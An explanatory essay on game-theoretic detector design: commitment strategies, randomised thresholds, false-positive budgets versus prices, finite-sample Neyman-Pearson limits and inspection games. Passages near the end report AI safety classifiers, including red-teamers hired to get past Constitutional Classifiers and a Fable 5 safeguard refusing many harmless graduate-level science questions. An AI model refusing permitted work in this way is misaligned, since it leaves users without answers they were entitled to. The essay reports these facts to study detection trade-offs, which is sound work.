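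The guarantee also requires that the leader can commit to a randomised strategy. Conitzer notes that committing to a pure strategy is not always wise. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who commits to rock always loses, while one who commits to playing each option with equal probability loses nothing by announcing it. In the upload example, the best deterministic classifier gives the attacker a payoff of 5, compared with 2.63 when the defender randomises in simultaneous play. A defender who can't randomise secretly may therefore be better off if the attacker never learns the rule.

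Leonardos and Melolidakis prove a related result for games without certain ties. If the leader's best commitment is a pure strategy, that strategy and the follower's response form a Nash equilibrium. A leader must therefore randomise to do better than in every Nash equilibrium. They also show that if every action has a positive probability in a Nash equilibrium, a player can strictly gain by committing unless the equilibrium strategy is that player's maxmin strategy. The unequal-harm example follows this pattern, since the equilibrium classifier doesn't minimise the defender's worst-case loss and the defender does better by committing.

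### Patrols, tours and shared records

Security agencies have used software based on Stackelberg games to plan police checkpoints at Los Angeles airport and assign US air marshals to flights. Korzhyk and colleagues asked whether the software's schedules would still be sensible if attackers struck without watching first. In their model, the attacker picks one target and the defender assigns patrols. Covering a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, by amounts that can differ from target to target.

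They first show that the defender's Nash strategies are exactly those that minimise the attacker's best payoff, however unequal the harm. The proof makes the game zero-sum by replacing the defender's payoffs with the negative of the attacker's. To compensate, it multiplies the attacker's probability of choosing each target by the ratio of how much coverage reduces the defender's loss to how much it reduces the attacker's payoff. In the upload example, this ratio is 10 for large uploads and 1 for medium ones, so a mix of 180 medium to 1 large in the game with unequal harm becomes 180 to 10, or 18 to 1, as found earlier in the zero-sum game.

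Their main result is that every optimal commitment is also a Nash strategy if a patrol that can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of it. Suppose that a commitment gave the attacker more than the minimum possible payoff. The defender could then start from a strategy that achieves the minimum and remove just enough coverage from the attacker's favourite targets to keep them the favourites. Those targets would still have more coverage than under the original commitment, so the defender would do better and the original commitment could not have been optimal. A defender at the airport can therefore use the Stackelberg strategy without knowing whether attackers watch the patrols.

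The same reasoning applies to classifiers that see each attack as it is. Flagging an event less often never puts a classifier over its false-positive budget, just as dropping a target never overstretches a patrol. This is why unequal harm changed the losses in the table above but not the classifier.

Air marshals don't have this freedom, because they have to fly whole tours. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with one marshal and two tours of two flights each. The attacker is interested only in the flights on the first tour, and the defender would much prefer an attack on the first flight to one on the second. With simultaneous moves, the marshal always takes the first tour, so the attacker does better by targeting the second flight, and the defender gets a payoff of −2. A defender who commits first sends the marshal on the first tour only half the time. The attacker then chooses the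 first flight, and the defender gets 9.5. But such cases were very rare in their experiments with random games.

In detection, a record that several attacks share has the same effect as a tour. Suppose an intruder has two ways to send out data, and the monitor records only totals. The plain method always produces a medium total. The intruder gains 5 from it, and the defender loses 5. The stealthy method produces a medium total half the time and a small one otherwise. The intruder gains only 4 from it, but it exposes sensitive files and the defender loses 40.

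| | Medium totals inspected | Small totals inspected | Intruder's method | Defender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous moves | 56% | 0% | Stealthy | 28.9 |
| Defender commits | 35% | 2% | Plain | 3.3 |

Both classifiers have a false-positive rate of 5%. With simultaneous moves, the defender uses the whole budget on medium totals, where it catches the most attacks, and the intruder responds by using the stealthy method. A defender who commits first inspects fewer medium totals, to keep the plain method just as attractive, and uses the rest of the budget on small totals, to make the stealthy method less attractive. This classifier works only if the defender is committed to it, because once the intruder had settled on the plain method, the defender would prefer to inspect more medium totals, and an intruder who couldn't see the classifier would expect that.

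Committing first can also change the result when an attacker strikes several targets at once. In an example from Korzhyk and colleagues, the attacker can hit two of three targets and the defender can cover one. If the first target is attacked, the defender loses 10 if it is covered and 11 if it is not. At each of the other two, coverage reduces the loss from 3 to 0. With simultaneous moves, the defender leaves the first target uncovered, the attacker always hits it, and the defender loses 12.5 in all. A defender who commits first covers that target two thirds of the time, which is enough to send both attacks to the other targets, and loses 5. In their experiments with several simultaneous attacks, the Stackelberg strategy was not a Nash strategy in a relatively large number of games. The defender may therefore have a stronger reason to publish a commitment against an intruder who can run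 several uploads in parallel than against one who sends a single file.

### Randomising over thresholds on a ROC curve

Lisý, Kessl and Pevný (2014), in *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, compare the two orders on real detectors. They take an existing detector and ask which threshold, or mix of thresholds, its owner should use. In their running example, an attacker trying to break into a server chooses how many passwords to guess per second, and the defender chooses how many attempts per second should raise an alarm. A low threshold catches weaker attacks but also flags users who have forgotten their passwords.

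The defender picks a threshold *t*. The attacker also picks a threshold and plays the strongest attack that would pass it. If the defender's threshold is at least as high, the attack succeeds, and otherwise the monitor detects it. The defender's cost has two parts. The background cost depends only on the defender's threshold:

(false-positive rate) × *C* + (share of attacks missed) × (cost of a miss),

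where *C* is the price of a false alarm. It covers harmless users and attackers who never adapt, and the detector's ROC curve supplies the two rates. The other part is the damage from adaptive attackers whose attacks get through.

In Lisý and colleagues' experiments, the penalty for false alarms was 15, and half the attackers were adaptive. A successful attack gained up to 10, in proportion to its strength, and a detected attacker lost 2 because the defender blocked the address. The attacker could also choose not to attack, for a payoff of 0. The ROC curves came from an intrusion detection system and had 100 points each. The defender could randomise over ten evenly spaced false-positive rates and the best fixed threshold.

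In a password-guessing detector, a defender who commits uses the high threshold with the lowest background cost 54% of the time. The defender uses lower thresholds the rest of the time, just often enough to make strong attacks unprofitable. The attacker responds with the weakest attack that any of these thresholds would require, which is less than half as strong as the attack that would succeed against the best fixed threshold. With simultaneous moves, the attacker spreads attacks almost evenly over all the thresholds in use, because the defender could exploit a predictable attacker. According to Lisý and colleagues, this is the main reason the defender does worse without commitment.

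They repeated the calculation for 34 more ROC curves and measured how much lower the defender's cost was at each equilibrium than with the best fixed threshold.

| | Smallest reduction | Average | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous moves (Nash) | 0.5% | 9% | 14% |
| Defender commits (Stackelberg) | 5% | 15% | 20% |

The best fixed threshold already takes adaptive attackers into account, but for the two detectors discussed in detail it was only slightly better than a threshold chosen as if attackers never adapted. Most of the gain therefore comes from randomising, and moving first adds a further gain about two thirds as large. Randomising between just two thresholds still gave a substantial reduction. With two thresholds, the two equilibria had the same probabilities over much of the range of possible thresholds, though they led to different costs.

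In this game, unlike in patrol games, the two orders of play may lead to different strategies. The penalty for a detected attack hurts the attacker without benefiting the defender, so one side's stake in an attack isn't a fixed multiple of the other's. Lowering a threshold also changes the losses from false alarms and missed non-adaptive attacks, and patrol games have no equivalent losses.

The results assume no limit on false alarms. In 13.5% of cases, the defender who commits to the password detector's optimal mix uses a threshold with a false-positive rate of almost 80%. That threshold alone adds more than ten percentage points to the average false-positive rate, so the strategy would be impossible under the 5% limit of the upload example. The results therefore show how much the order of moves can matter when a defender may accept as many false alarms as seem worthwhile.

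#### A repair that attackers can exploit

Statisticians usually assume that a ROC curve never bends inwards, because randomising between thresholds can remove any inward bend. Suppose a detector has a strict, a middle and a lenient threshold, and the middle one detects fewer attacks than a coin toss between the other two would at the same false-positive rate. The standard advice is to replace the middle threshold with the coin toss, which raises the detection rate without changing the false-positive rate.

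Lisý and colleagues point out that replacing the middle threshold with a coin toss between the strict and lenient ones is correct only if attackers don't respond. An adaptive attacker facing the middle threshold chooses the strongest attack that passes it. Against the coin toss, the attacker aims at one of the other two thresholds, which can change the damage considerably. Suppose that the strongest attacks to pass the strict, middle and lenient thresholds are worth 2, 4 and 10, that the defender loses what a successful attacker gains, and that a detected attacker loses 2. With the middle threshold, the defender always loses 4. With the coin toss, the attack worth 10 succeeds half the time and has an expected payoff of 4, twice that of the attack worth 2, which always succeeds. The attacker therefore chooses the stronger attack, and the defender loses 5 on average. If the middle threshold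 let through attacks worth 7, the coin toss would reduce the defender's loss from 7 to 5. The defender therefore has to keep the original thresholds as options and solve for the equilibrium to determine which to use.

### When the attacker leads

Hu and colleagues reverse the roles, so the attacker moves first by committing to a way of rewriting a user's messages. The detector, unaware of the rewriting, then applies the Neyman-Pearson test designed for the original messages. The attacker's objective includes a penalty of λ for each unit of relative entropy between the altered and original messages.

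The best strategy for the attacker is to leave harmless users' messages alone. For abnormal users, the attacker multiplies the probability of every message that would raise an alarm by exp(−1/λ), then scales all the probabilities up so that they add to 1. If the test originally detected a share *d* of abnormal users, it now detects

*d* exp(−1/λ) / (*d* exp(−1/λ) + 1 − *d*).

A detection rate of 80% falls to 60% when λ is 1 and to 3% when λ is 0.2. The false-positive rate doesn't change, so the defender can't detect the drop by monitoring false alarms.

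Although the attacker is formally the leader, the order of moves has little effect in this model. The detector uses the same test whatever the attacker does, so the attacker is best-responding to a fixed classifier, and the poor result comes from the defender's choice of classifier. An attacker who leads against a defender who responds to the attacker's strategy gains much less. In the zero-sum upload example, such an attacker gets 2.63, as in every other order of moves. If the defender loses 100 from an undetected large upload, an attacker who commits first can get close to 2.76 by sending slightly more than one large upload for every 180 medium ones. The defender then inspects every large upload and has less of the budget left for medium ones.

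Hu and colleagues also study a detector that knows about the tampering. They model this as a signalling game, in which an informed player sends a message and an uninformed player uses it to update a belief before acting. The attacker knows whether the user is harmless and can alter the message either way. The detector sees the message but not the attacker's strategy, so it isn't a follower in the Stackelberg sense. In equilibrium, each side's strategy is a best response to the other's.

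The detector raises an alarm when the probability that the user is harmless, given the message, is below a limit α. This differs from a false-positive budget, because it limits the chance that an alarm is false instead of the share of harmless events that raise one. It amounts to flagging a message if it is more than β times as likely to come from an abnormal user as from a harmless one, where

β = (harmless users per abnormal user) × (1/α − 1).

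In equilibrium, the attacker blends the two distributions over a middle range of messages until the likelihood ratio there is exactly β. The detector is then indifferent about flagging those messages, much as in the game of Dritsoula and colleagues, where attackers imitate harmless users on the events that the defender inspects at random. Messages that are stronger evidence of an abnormal user still raise an alarm, but the attacker makes them rarer. If the attacker can alter messages without penalty and β is at least 1, it can prevent alarms altogether, so awareness doesn't help the detector.

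They tested the detectors on 25,193 connection records from the KDD Cup 1999 collection, which came from a simulated US Air Force network. The only measurement was whether a login had failed, which happened in 97% of intrusions and 29% of normal connections. The aware detector had a better ROC curve than the unaware one and, over most of its range, than a robust detector designed for the least favourable distributions. But 47% of the records were intrusions, a much larger share than under normal conditions. With that share and a limit of 5%, β is about 22. If one connection in 10,000 were an intrusion, β would be about 190,000, and no single login could provide that much evidence.

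Which side leads may depend on how often each adapts. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* shows that an organisation can make itself the leader or the follower by changing how often it updates its classifier. In some standard learning problems, both the organisation and the people it classifies prefer those people to lead. However, strategic classification also covers people such as loan applicants, whose interests partly coincide with the organisation's, whereas an intruder's usually don't. A defender who keeps adjusting to the latest attacks gives up the chance to steer intruders towards less harmful ones.

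## A fixed budget or a price for false alarms

So far, the defender in the upload example has had to accept a false-positive limit of 5%. An organisation that sets its own limit needs to know what it would gain by raising that limit. It might also prefer to put a price on each false alarm and let the false-positive rate follow from that price.

### What a larger budget buys

The optimal classifier inspects an event worth *R* with probability 1 − *V*/*R* and does not inspect events worth less than *V*. The relationship between the budget and *V* therefore depends on which upload sizes are worth more than *V*.

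When *V* is between 5 and 10, the defender inspects only large uploads, which make up 1% of harmless hours. The false-positive rate is then 0.01(1 − *V*/10), and setting it equal to φ gives *V* = 10 − 1000φ. *V* falls to 5 at a budget of 0.5%. With a larger budget, the defender also has to inspect medium uploads, and the false-positive rate becomes 0.10 − 0.019*V*, as in the calculation for the 5% budget. *V* reaches 1 at a budget of 8.1%, beyond which the defender has to inspect small uploads too.

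| Budget | Sizes inspected | Attacker's value *V* | Fall in *V* per extra percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.5% | Large | 10 − 1000φ | 10 |
| 0.5% to 8.1% | Medium and large | (0.1 − φ)/0.019 | 0.526 |
| 8.1% to 100% | All | (1 − φ)/0.919 | 0.011 |

Raising the false-positive budget from 0 to 0.5% halves the attacker's payoff from 10 to 5. Raising it further to 8.1% reduces the payoff to 1, and going from there to 100% reduces it to 0. The first increase has such a large effect because large uploads are rare among harmless records.

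Each extra percentage point of budget helps the defender no more than the one before, in this example or any other. Suppose a defender has the best classifier for a 2% budget and the best one for a 6% budget, and uses each half the time. The average false-positive rate is 4%, and the attacker can expect at most the average of the two values. The best classifier for 4% must do at least as well for the defender. The curve of *V* against φ is therefore convex and never gets steeper as φ rises. This argument doesn't use the closed form, so it also applies when the monitor sees only the total of the attacker's and the user's uploads.

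### The price behind a budget

The steepness of the curve shows how much one more unit of false alarms is worth to the defender. In optimisation theory this number is the Lagrange multiplier of the false-positive limit. It comes from replacing the limit with a charge. Instead of obeying φ, the defender pays λ for each unit by which the false-positive rate exceeds φ, and gets the same amount back for each unit below it. The defender then minimises

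exploitability of *c* + λ × (false-positive rate of *c* − φ).

For a classifier within the budget, the second term is zero or negative, so the minimum can't be higher than *V*. Every price therefore gives a lower bound on what the attacker can get. With a budget of 5%, a price of 40 gives a bound of 2.24 and a price of 60 gives 2.30. A price of 1/0.019, or about 52.6, gives 2.63, which equals *V*. The best bound matches the true optimum, a property called strong duality, because the curve is convex. The price that gives this bound is the curve's steepness at φ.

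A price of 52.6 applies to a rise in the false-positive rate from 0% to 100%, or 0.526 per percentage point. The 52.6 corresponds to λ in the game of Dritsoula and colleagues, which is the price of one false alarm multiplied by the number of harmless events per attack. With 10,000 harmless records per attack, the price of one false alarm is about 0.005. An undetected large upload, which counts as a loss of 10, is then as bad as about 1,900 false alarms.

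Tian and Feng (2021), in *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning*, use the same link to compute classifiers that must respect limits on several kinds of error. Once each limit is replaced by a penalty, the best classifier multiplies the probability of each class by the penalty for getting that class wrong and picks the class with the highest product. One of their algorithms searches for the penalties that give the highest lower bound. If the limits can't all be met together, the bound grows indefinitely, which reveals the conflict. A single false-positive limit can't cause this problem, since a classifier that flags nothing always meets it.

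Every budget in the upload example corresponds to at least one price, but a price doesn't always determine a budget. A defender who pays λ and has no limit chooses the rate that minimises *V* + λφ:

| Price λ | Total loss at 0.5% | Total loss at 5% | Total loss at 8.1% | Best rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5.20 | 4.63 | 4.24 | 8.1% |
| 52.6 | 5.26 | 5.26 | 5.26 | Any from 0.5% to 8.1% |
| 60 | 5.30 | 5.63 | 5.86 | 0.5% |

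No price on false alarms makes a 5% false-positive rate the defender's only best choice. The defender chooses 8.1% at prices from about 1.1 to 52.6, and 0.5% at prices from 52.6 to 1,000. A defender who sets the price at 52.6 to get 5% still has to specify that rate separately.

This is partly because there are only three upload sizes. If rewards vary continuously, the curve bends smoothly and each price selects one rate. A price that rises with the number of false alarms also selects one rate. With a total penalty of 526φ², for example, the marginal price is 1,052φ, which equals 52.6 at a rate of 5%. A budget is the extreme case, where the price is zero up to the limit and infinite above it.

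### Knowing the budget or knowing the price

Setting a false-alarm price requires an estimate of how common attacks are. Suppose the defender counts each false alarm as a loss of 0.006 and expects one attack for every 10,000 harmless records. Then λ is 60, and the best false-positive rate is 0.5%. If attacks are actually 1.5 times as common, λ is 40 and the best rate is 8.1%. A monitor that reads 10,000 harmless records a day would raise 50 false alarms a day at the first rate and 810 at the second. With a fixed budget, neither the rate nor the classifier depends on how common attacks are.

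The loss from choosing the wrong rate is much smaller than this jump suggests. At a price of 40, a defender who stays at 0.5% loses 5.20 per attack instead of 4.24. But an organisation that has hired people to check 50 alarms a day can't check 810, and a constant price doesn't account for that limit.

The costs may also be unknown. *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (Huang, 2026) gives the example of medical screening, where a wrong result can cause anxiety and pain that are hard to express as a cost. Clinicians instead fix the accuracy for one group of patients, such as those with the disease, and maximize it for the other. *Imbalanced classification* (2020) adds that cost-sensitive learning gives no explicit control over the false-positive rate.

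A price works better than a budget when the defender can measure the loss from each false alarm. A bank probably loses more by wrongly blocking a €700 payment than a €7 one, but a budget counts each as one false alarm, while a price can differ between them. With a price, the choice of classifier also depends on how much damage attacks do. If every attack in the upload example became 50 times as harmful, a defender with a price of 40 would start flagging everything, but a defender with a 5% budget would keep the same classifier, because the closed form depends only on the ratios between rewards.

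The AI company Anthropic reasoned in a similar way about its model Claude Fable 5, although it didn't publish a numerical price for false positives. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked and sent to a less capable model. It expected many false positives but accepted them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. In August 2026 it introduced a more precise classifier, which diverted about 85% fewer biology queries in its tests. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic again chose a wide safety margin, this time because of the model's ability in computer security.

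Fable 5 also shows how an average rate can hide where false alarms occur. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports tests by Vals AI, which evaluates language models. When a safeguard stopped Fable 5 from answering, Vals AI let another model answer instead. Counting those cases as failures lowered the overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but it lowered the score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56%. A defender can protect particular groups of harmless users by setting a separate limit for each group, but every extra limit rules out some classifiers, so the attacker's value may rise.

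### A limit on the average or on every draw

The budget of Petrova and colleagues limits only the defender's average false-positive rate. If every rule the defender may draw has to respect the limit by itself, the attacker's value at 5% rises from 2.63 to 5. How much the stricter version matters depends on the budget:

| Budget | Attacker's value, limit on the average | Attacker's value, limit on every rule |
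|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.00 | 10.00 |
| 1% | 4.74 | 5.00 |
| 5% | 2.63 | 5.00 |
| 8.1% | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 9% | 0.99 | 3.33 |
| 10% | 0.98 | 1.00 |

When the limit applies to every rule, the value falls in steps as the limit rises. Below 9%, no permitted rule can flag medium uploads, so raising the limit from 1% to 8% does not lower the value. At 9%, the defender can alternate between flagging all medium uploads and flagging all large ones. At 10%, a single rule can flag both.

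Part of the problem is how the defender builds the random mix of rules. Dritsoula and colleagues use nested threshold rules, so the broadest one flags everything the others flag and produces most of the false alarms.

A monitor that can distinguish records more finely could use a secret key to turn each record's exact time into an unpredictable number between 0 and 1, then flag medium uploads with a number below 0.47 and large ones with a number below 0.74. Each key gives a fixed rule that flags about 5% of harmless records. An attacker who doesn't know the key still faces the same chances of detection, so the attacker's value is again about 2.63. A limit on every rule therefore hurts the defender mainly when the defender can't divide events in this way, as when each rule is a complete layout of physical sensors.

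### Alarm counts when attacks are rare

At 10,000 harmless records a day, a 5% budget allows 500 false alarms. If each one takes five minutes to check, checking them all takes almost 42 hours, a full day's work for five people.

Suppose an intruder sends one medium upload every ten days. In that time the optimal classifier raises about 5,000 false alarms and has a 47% chance of catching the attack. Only about one alarm in 10,600 is real, and staff spend an average of 880 hours per attack found. Reducing the budget to 0.5% cuts false alarms to 500 every ten days, but the monitor then inspects only large uploads, so the intruder's medium ones always get through.

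Such ratios can make people stop paying attention. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) warns that even a relatively low false-positive rate may lead users to distrust a detector and ignore its warnings. If staff ignore alarms, inspection no longer stops attacks and the calculation of *V* fails. The damage from false alarms may then rise sharply above some number per day, and a budget expresses that threshold more easily than a constant price does.

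### Keeping to the limit with a finite sample

The calculations so far assume that the defender knows exactly how often harmless users produce each event. In practice the defender has only a sample of past records, and a classifier that flags 5% of the sample may flag more than 5% of future events. Neyman-Pearson classification is the study of how to learn a classifier from data while keeping one type of error below a limit.

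Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, show that the obvious way to enforce a false-positive limit often fails. They generated 1,000 data sets, each with 1,000 observations, about half of them harmless. For each data set they chose the lowest threshold that flagged at most 5% of the harmless observations. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true false-positive rate below 5%. Cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside part of the data for testing, did no better. Both methods set the estimated rate at the limit with no safety margin, so by chance the true rate is above the limit about as often as below it.

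Their solution works with any classifier that gives events a score and flags those above a threshold. The defender sets aside *n* harmless records that played no part in training, sorts their scores from lowest to highest, and uses the *k*th score as the threshold. To see how risky a given *k* is, consider the ideal threshold, which exactly 5% of harmless events exceed. The chosen threshold is too low only if at least *k* of the *n* scores fall below the ideal one. Each score does so with probability 95%, so for a general limit α the probability of breaking the limit is

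Σ C(*n*, *j*)(1 − α)^*j* α^(*n*−*j*), with *j* running from *k* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* records out of *n*. The defender picks the smallest *k* for which this probability is at most a chosen tolerance δ. The formula requires no assumption about the shape of the data or the quality of the score, and statisticians call a method like this an order-statistic rule, after their name for a value's place in a sorted list.

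The safest choice is to use the highest harmless score as the threshold. The probability of breaking the limit is then (1 − α)^*n*, and if even this exceeds δ, the sample is too small. For a 5% limit with 95% confidence, the defender needs at least 59 harmless records, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Stricter limits need many more:

| False-positive limit | Harmless records needed for 95% confidence |
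|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 |

The same rule can set *V* for the randomised classifier in the upload example. The defender multiplies the reward of each event by a fresh random number between 0 and 1 and uses the product as the score. An event worth *R* then scores above *V* with probability 1 − *V*/*R*, which is how often the optimal classifier inspects it. The defender sorts the scores of the harmless records and sets *V* to the *k*th, which meets the limit with the desired confidence.

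Requiring this confidence makes detection worse when the sample is small. With 59 records, the true false-positive rate averages only about 1.7%, and at that rate the attacker earns 4.39 instead of 2.63. With 1,000 records, the defender can set the threshold so that 38 of them lie above it. The rate then averages about 3.9%, at which the attacker earns 3.21. More records bring the rate closer to 5%.

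Researchers still build on this rule. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies it to data in multidimensional arrays. The software package *HNPclassifier* (2026) extends it to classes ranked by priority, such as degrees of severity, and sets a separate limit on how often the classifier assigns cases from each class to a less serious one.

Huang considers the problem of having no records to set aside. His classifier flags a case when a weighted sum of its measurements exceeds a threshold, and he fits the weights and the threshold to the same data. Choosing the weights that look best on a sample favours those that benefited from chance, so the classifier misses its accuracy target even on average. Huang proves that this bias shrinks as the sample grows, and he corrects for it by repeatedly splitting the data in half and comparing each half's threshold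 with the one the other half would require. One version of his method meets the target on average, and another meets it with high probability. An organisation that trains a single detector would normally want the second, since it can't offset one bad detector with many good ones.

Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, limit both kinds of error by letting the classifier leave difficult cases undecided. Among the cases it decides, the error rate for each class must stay below its own limit, and the method tries to leave as few cases undecided as possible. They tested it on records used to predict whether defendants would reoffend, with a limit of 25% for each kind of error. The rule of Tong and colleagues, which has to decide every case, kept the first kind of error below the limit, but the second was well above it. The new method usually kept both below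 the limit.

A security team could send the undecided cases to an analyst. However, the guarantee requires the distribution of events within each class to stay the same, although the classes may become more or less common. Harmless users may meet this condition, but an attacker who adapts to the classifier won't. Against such an attacker, the guarantee can therefore still limit false alarms but not missed attacks.

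### When harmless behaviour changes

Harmless behaviour changes too, though more slowly. Suppose the users in the upload example start sharing videos, and medium uploads rise from 9% to 18% of the total, replacing small ones. The old classifier still inspects 47% of medium uploads and 74% of large ones, so its false-positive rate rises from 5% to 9.3%, which means extra work for the staff. The attacker's expected payoff stays at 2.63 because it depends only on the inspection probabilities. It rises to 3.78 when the defender returns to the 5% limit by inspecting a smaller share of medium uploads.

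*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) measured this effect on 14 months of malware data. The experiment trained a detector on the first three months, set its threshold for a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and tested it on each later month. The actual rate was 0.35% in one of those months and 0.62% in another. The detector still ranked malicious files above harmless ones almost perfectly, so a summary of its ROC curve barely reflected the increase. With monthly retraining, the rate stayed between 0.03% and 0.19%, except in one month when it reached 0.34%.

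The effect can be much larger over several years. *CITADEL* (2025) describes an earlier detector of malicious Android apps that missed almost no malware in later years, but only because it classified more and more harmless apps as malicious.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* recommends monitoring how often the threshold raises an alarm. This works well when attacks are rare, because nearly all alarms are then false, so the defender doesn't need to know which ones are real. In the example with 10,000 records a day, daily alarms would jump from about 500 to 930. Random daily variation is only about 20, so the defender would notice at once.

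Resetting the threshold requires new data, and a strict limit may need more than the defender can collect before behaviour changes again. A single computer produces 24 hourly records a day, so collecting 59 takes two and a half days, but collecting the 2,995 needed for a limit of 0.1% takes four months. Tong and colleagues also assume that records are independent, which hourly records from one user often aren't. A nightly backup, for instance, produces many similar records, from which the defender learns little more than from one. Pooling records from many users helps with both problems if the users behave alike.

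### Limits in use

Researchers commonly rate malware detectors by the share of malware they detect at a fixed false-positive rate. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) trained a standard detector on 2.6 million files collected over 52 weeks and tested it on 606,000 files from the following 12 weeks. It caught 94.48% of malicious files at a false-positive rate of 1%. Half of the test files were harmless, so that rate means about 3,000 false alarms. Joyce and colleagues note that many tasks require a rate below 0.1%, and that comparing detectors at such rates requires very large test sets. The detector did much worse on 6,315 malicious files that about 70 antivirus products had all initially missed, so a good result at a fixed rate may not carry over to attacks designed to evade detection.

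Developers of language models use similar limits for safety classifiers, which block harmful requests, such as those for help with chemical or biological weapons. A false positive is a refusal to answer a harmless question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of two designs so that each refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats with AI systems. They compared how well the designs resisted people hired to get past them. The testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the older design and two in 226,000 against the newer one. The rate was about half as high for the newer design, but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance.

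To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues also used two classifiers in sequence. In one version, a small model checked every conversation and passed about 10% to a larger model, which decided whether to refuse. The small model could raise many false alarms because they led only to a second check. The false-positive budget therefore had to cover only the final decision, while the computation required determined how many conversations the small model could pass on.

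Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its final system refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of real traffic with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 87% lower than the first generation's 0.38%. The older figure comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), where it represents only 19 additional refusals in a random sample of 5,000 conversations. Given sampling error, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 0.6%. A sample of that size would also be too small to guarantee a limit of 0.05% with 95% confidence, since the order-statistic rule requires at least 5,990 harmless cases.

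## Attackers who may choose not to attack

The intruder in the upload example always attacks, because failure carries no penalty and, at any false-positive limit below 100%, at least one upload has a positive expected payoff. An employee who would lose their job if caught stealing a file may decide not to steal. A defender facing such a person can try to deter attacks as well as limit the gain from them.

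The theory of deterrence by testing comes from inspection games, in which an inspector checks whether another party keeps to a rule. Researchers began developing these games in the 1960s for arms control and later applied them to nuclear safeguards, the checks by which the International Atomic Energy Agency verifies that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the ideal inspection scheme as one that induces legal behaviour.

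### Ticket inspectors in Munich

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) starts with a case that has no false alarms. In 1997 the city treasurer of Munich complained that ticket inspectors on public transport brought in only about half of what they cost. Suppose a ticket costs €3, the fine is €60, and checking one passenger costs the transport company €1.50. If inspectors check fewer than one passenger in 20, dodging the fare is cheaper than paying it, so everybody dodges and more checks would be profitable. If they check more than one in 20, everybody pays and the company could save money by stopping the checks. In the only equilibrium, inspectors check 5% of passengers, so the expected fine equals the fare, and 2.5% of passengers dodge, so the fines just cover the cost of the checks.

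The actual rate of checks in Munich roughly matched the prediction. Avenhaus attributes the missing fines partly to habitual fare dodgers who recognised the inspectors in time.

Each side's probabilities depend on the other side's payoffs, as in any mixed equilibrium. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) describes a similar game about crime, in which the inspector's reward for detecting an offender is separate from the offender's punishment. Doubling the punishment then halves the inspection rate and leaves the crime rate unchanged. In Munich, doubling the fine would also halve fare dodging, but only because the company keeps the fine.

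The company would not earn more by announcing its 5% rate, even if everybody then paid. It would collect €3 per passenger and spend 7.5 cents on checks, leaving €2.925, the same as in the equilibrium where some passengers dodge the fare. Fares and fines only move money between the two sides, so the game is strategically zero-sum. Nuclear safeguards are different, because a diversion of nuclear material harms the inspector's cause even if it is detected.

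### A test that can accuse the innocent

Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, treat inspection as a statistical test on data that the inspectee can manipulate. The inspector picks a test, and the inspectee picks either legal behaviour or a procedure for violating the rule. In a model of this kind, Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, use the following payoffs, with the inspector's first:

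| | No alarm | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Legal behaviour | 0, 0 | −*e*, −*h* |
| Violation | −1, 1 | −*a*, −*b* |

An undetected violation is the worst outcome for the inspector and the best for the inspectee. The inspector's losses from a false alarm (*e*) and a detected violation (*a*) are both less than 1. Usually *e* is smaller than *a*, since a detected violation means the safeguards failed to prevent it. The inspectee loses more from a detected violation (*b*) than from a false alarm (*h*).

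As a numerical example, suppose the intruder from the discussion of worst-case testing, who needs at least 40% of uploads to be medium or large, is now an employee who can also stay honest. The monitor tests one upload. The employee's payoff is 1 for an undetected theft, −4 for dismissal for theft, and −1 for a false alarm. The company's payoff is −0.1 for a false alarm and −0.5 for a detected theft.

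### Splitting the game in two

There are many possible tests and ways of violating, but Avenhaus and Zamir show that the players can choose among them separately from choosing a false-alarm rate α and deciding whether to violate. Every undetected violation is worth the same in their model, so an inspectee who has decided to violate wants only to escape detection. An inspector who has chosen α wants only to detect as many violations as possible at that rate. For a given α, the two therefore play a zero-sum game. Its solution consists of a test, a violation procedure and the lowest miss rate β(α) that the inspector can guarantee.

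That leaves a second game, in which the inspector chooses α and the inspectee decides whether to violate at all. This game is not zero-sum, because false alarms hurt both sides.

In a nuclear plant, the zero-sum game is about how to hide missing material. For each period, inspectors add what came in to the starting stock, subtract what went out, and compare the result with the stock at the end. Because of measurement errors, the difference is rarely zero even if nobody has taken anything. An operator who wants enough material for a weapon can take it all in one period or spread it over several. If the errors follow a bell curve, the inspector's best test adds up the differences from all periods and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold. If the test gave less weight to one period, the operator would do better to take the material then.

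How the operator divides up the diversion doesn't affect a test based on the total. Errors in the intermediate stocktakes also cancel, because each stocktake ends one period and begins the next. If the diverted amount is twice the standard deviation of the total's error, the test detects 64% of diversions at a false-alarm rate of 5%. These results don't depend on what either side stands to gain or lose.

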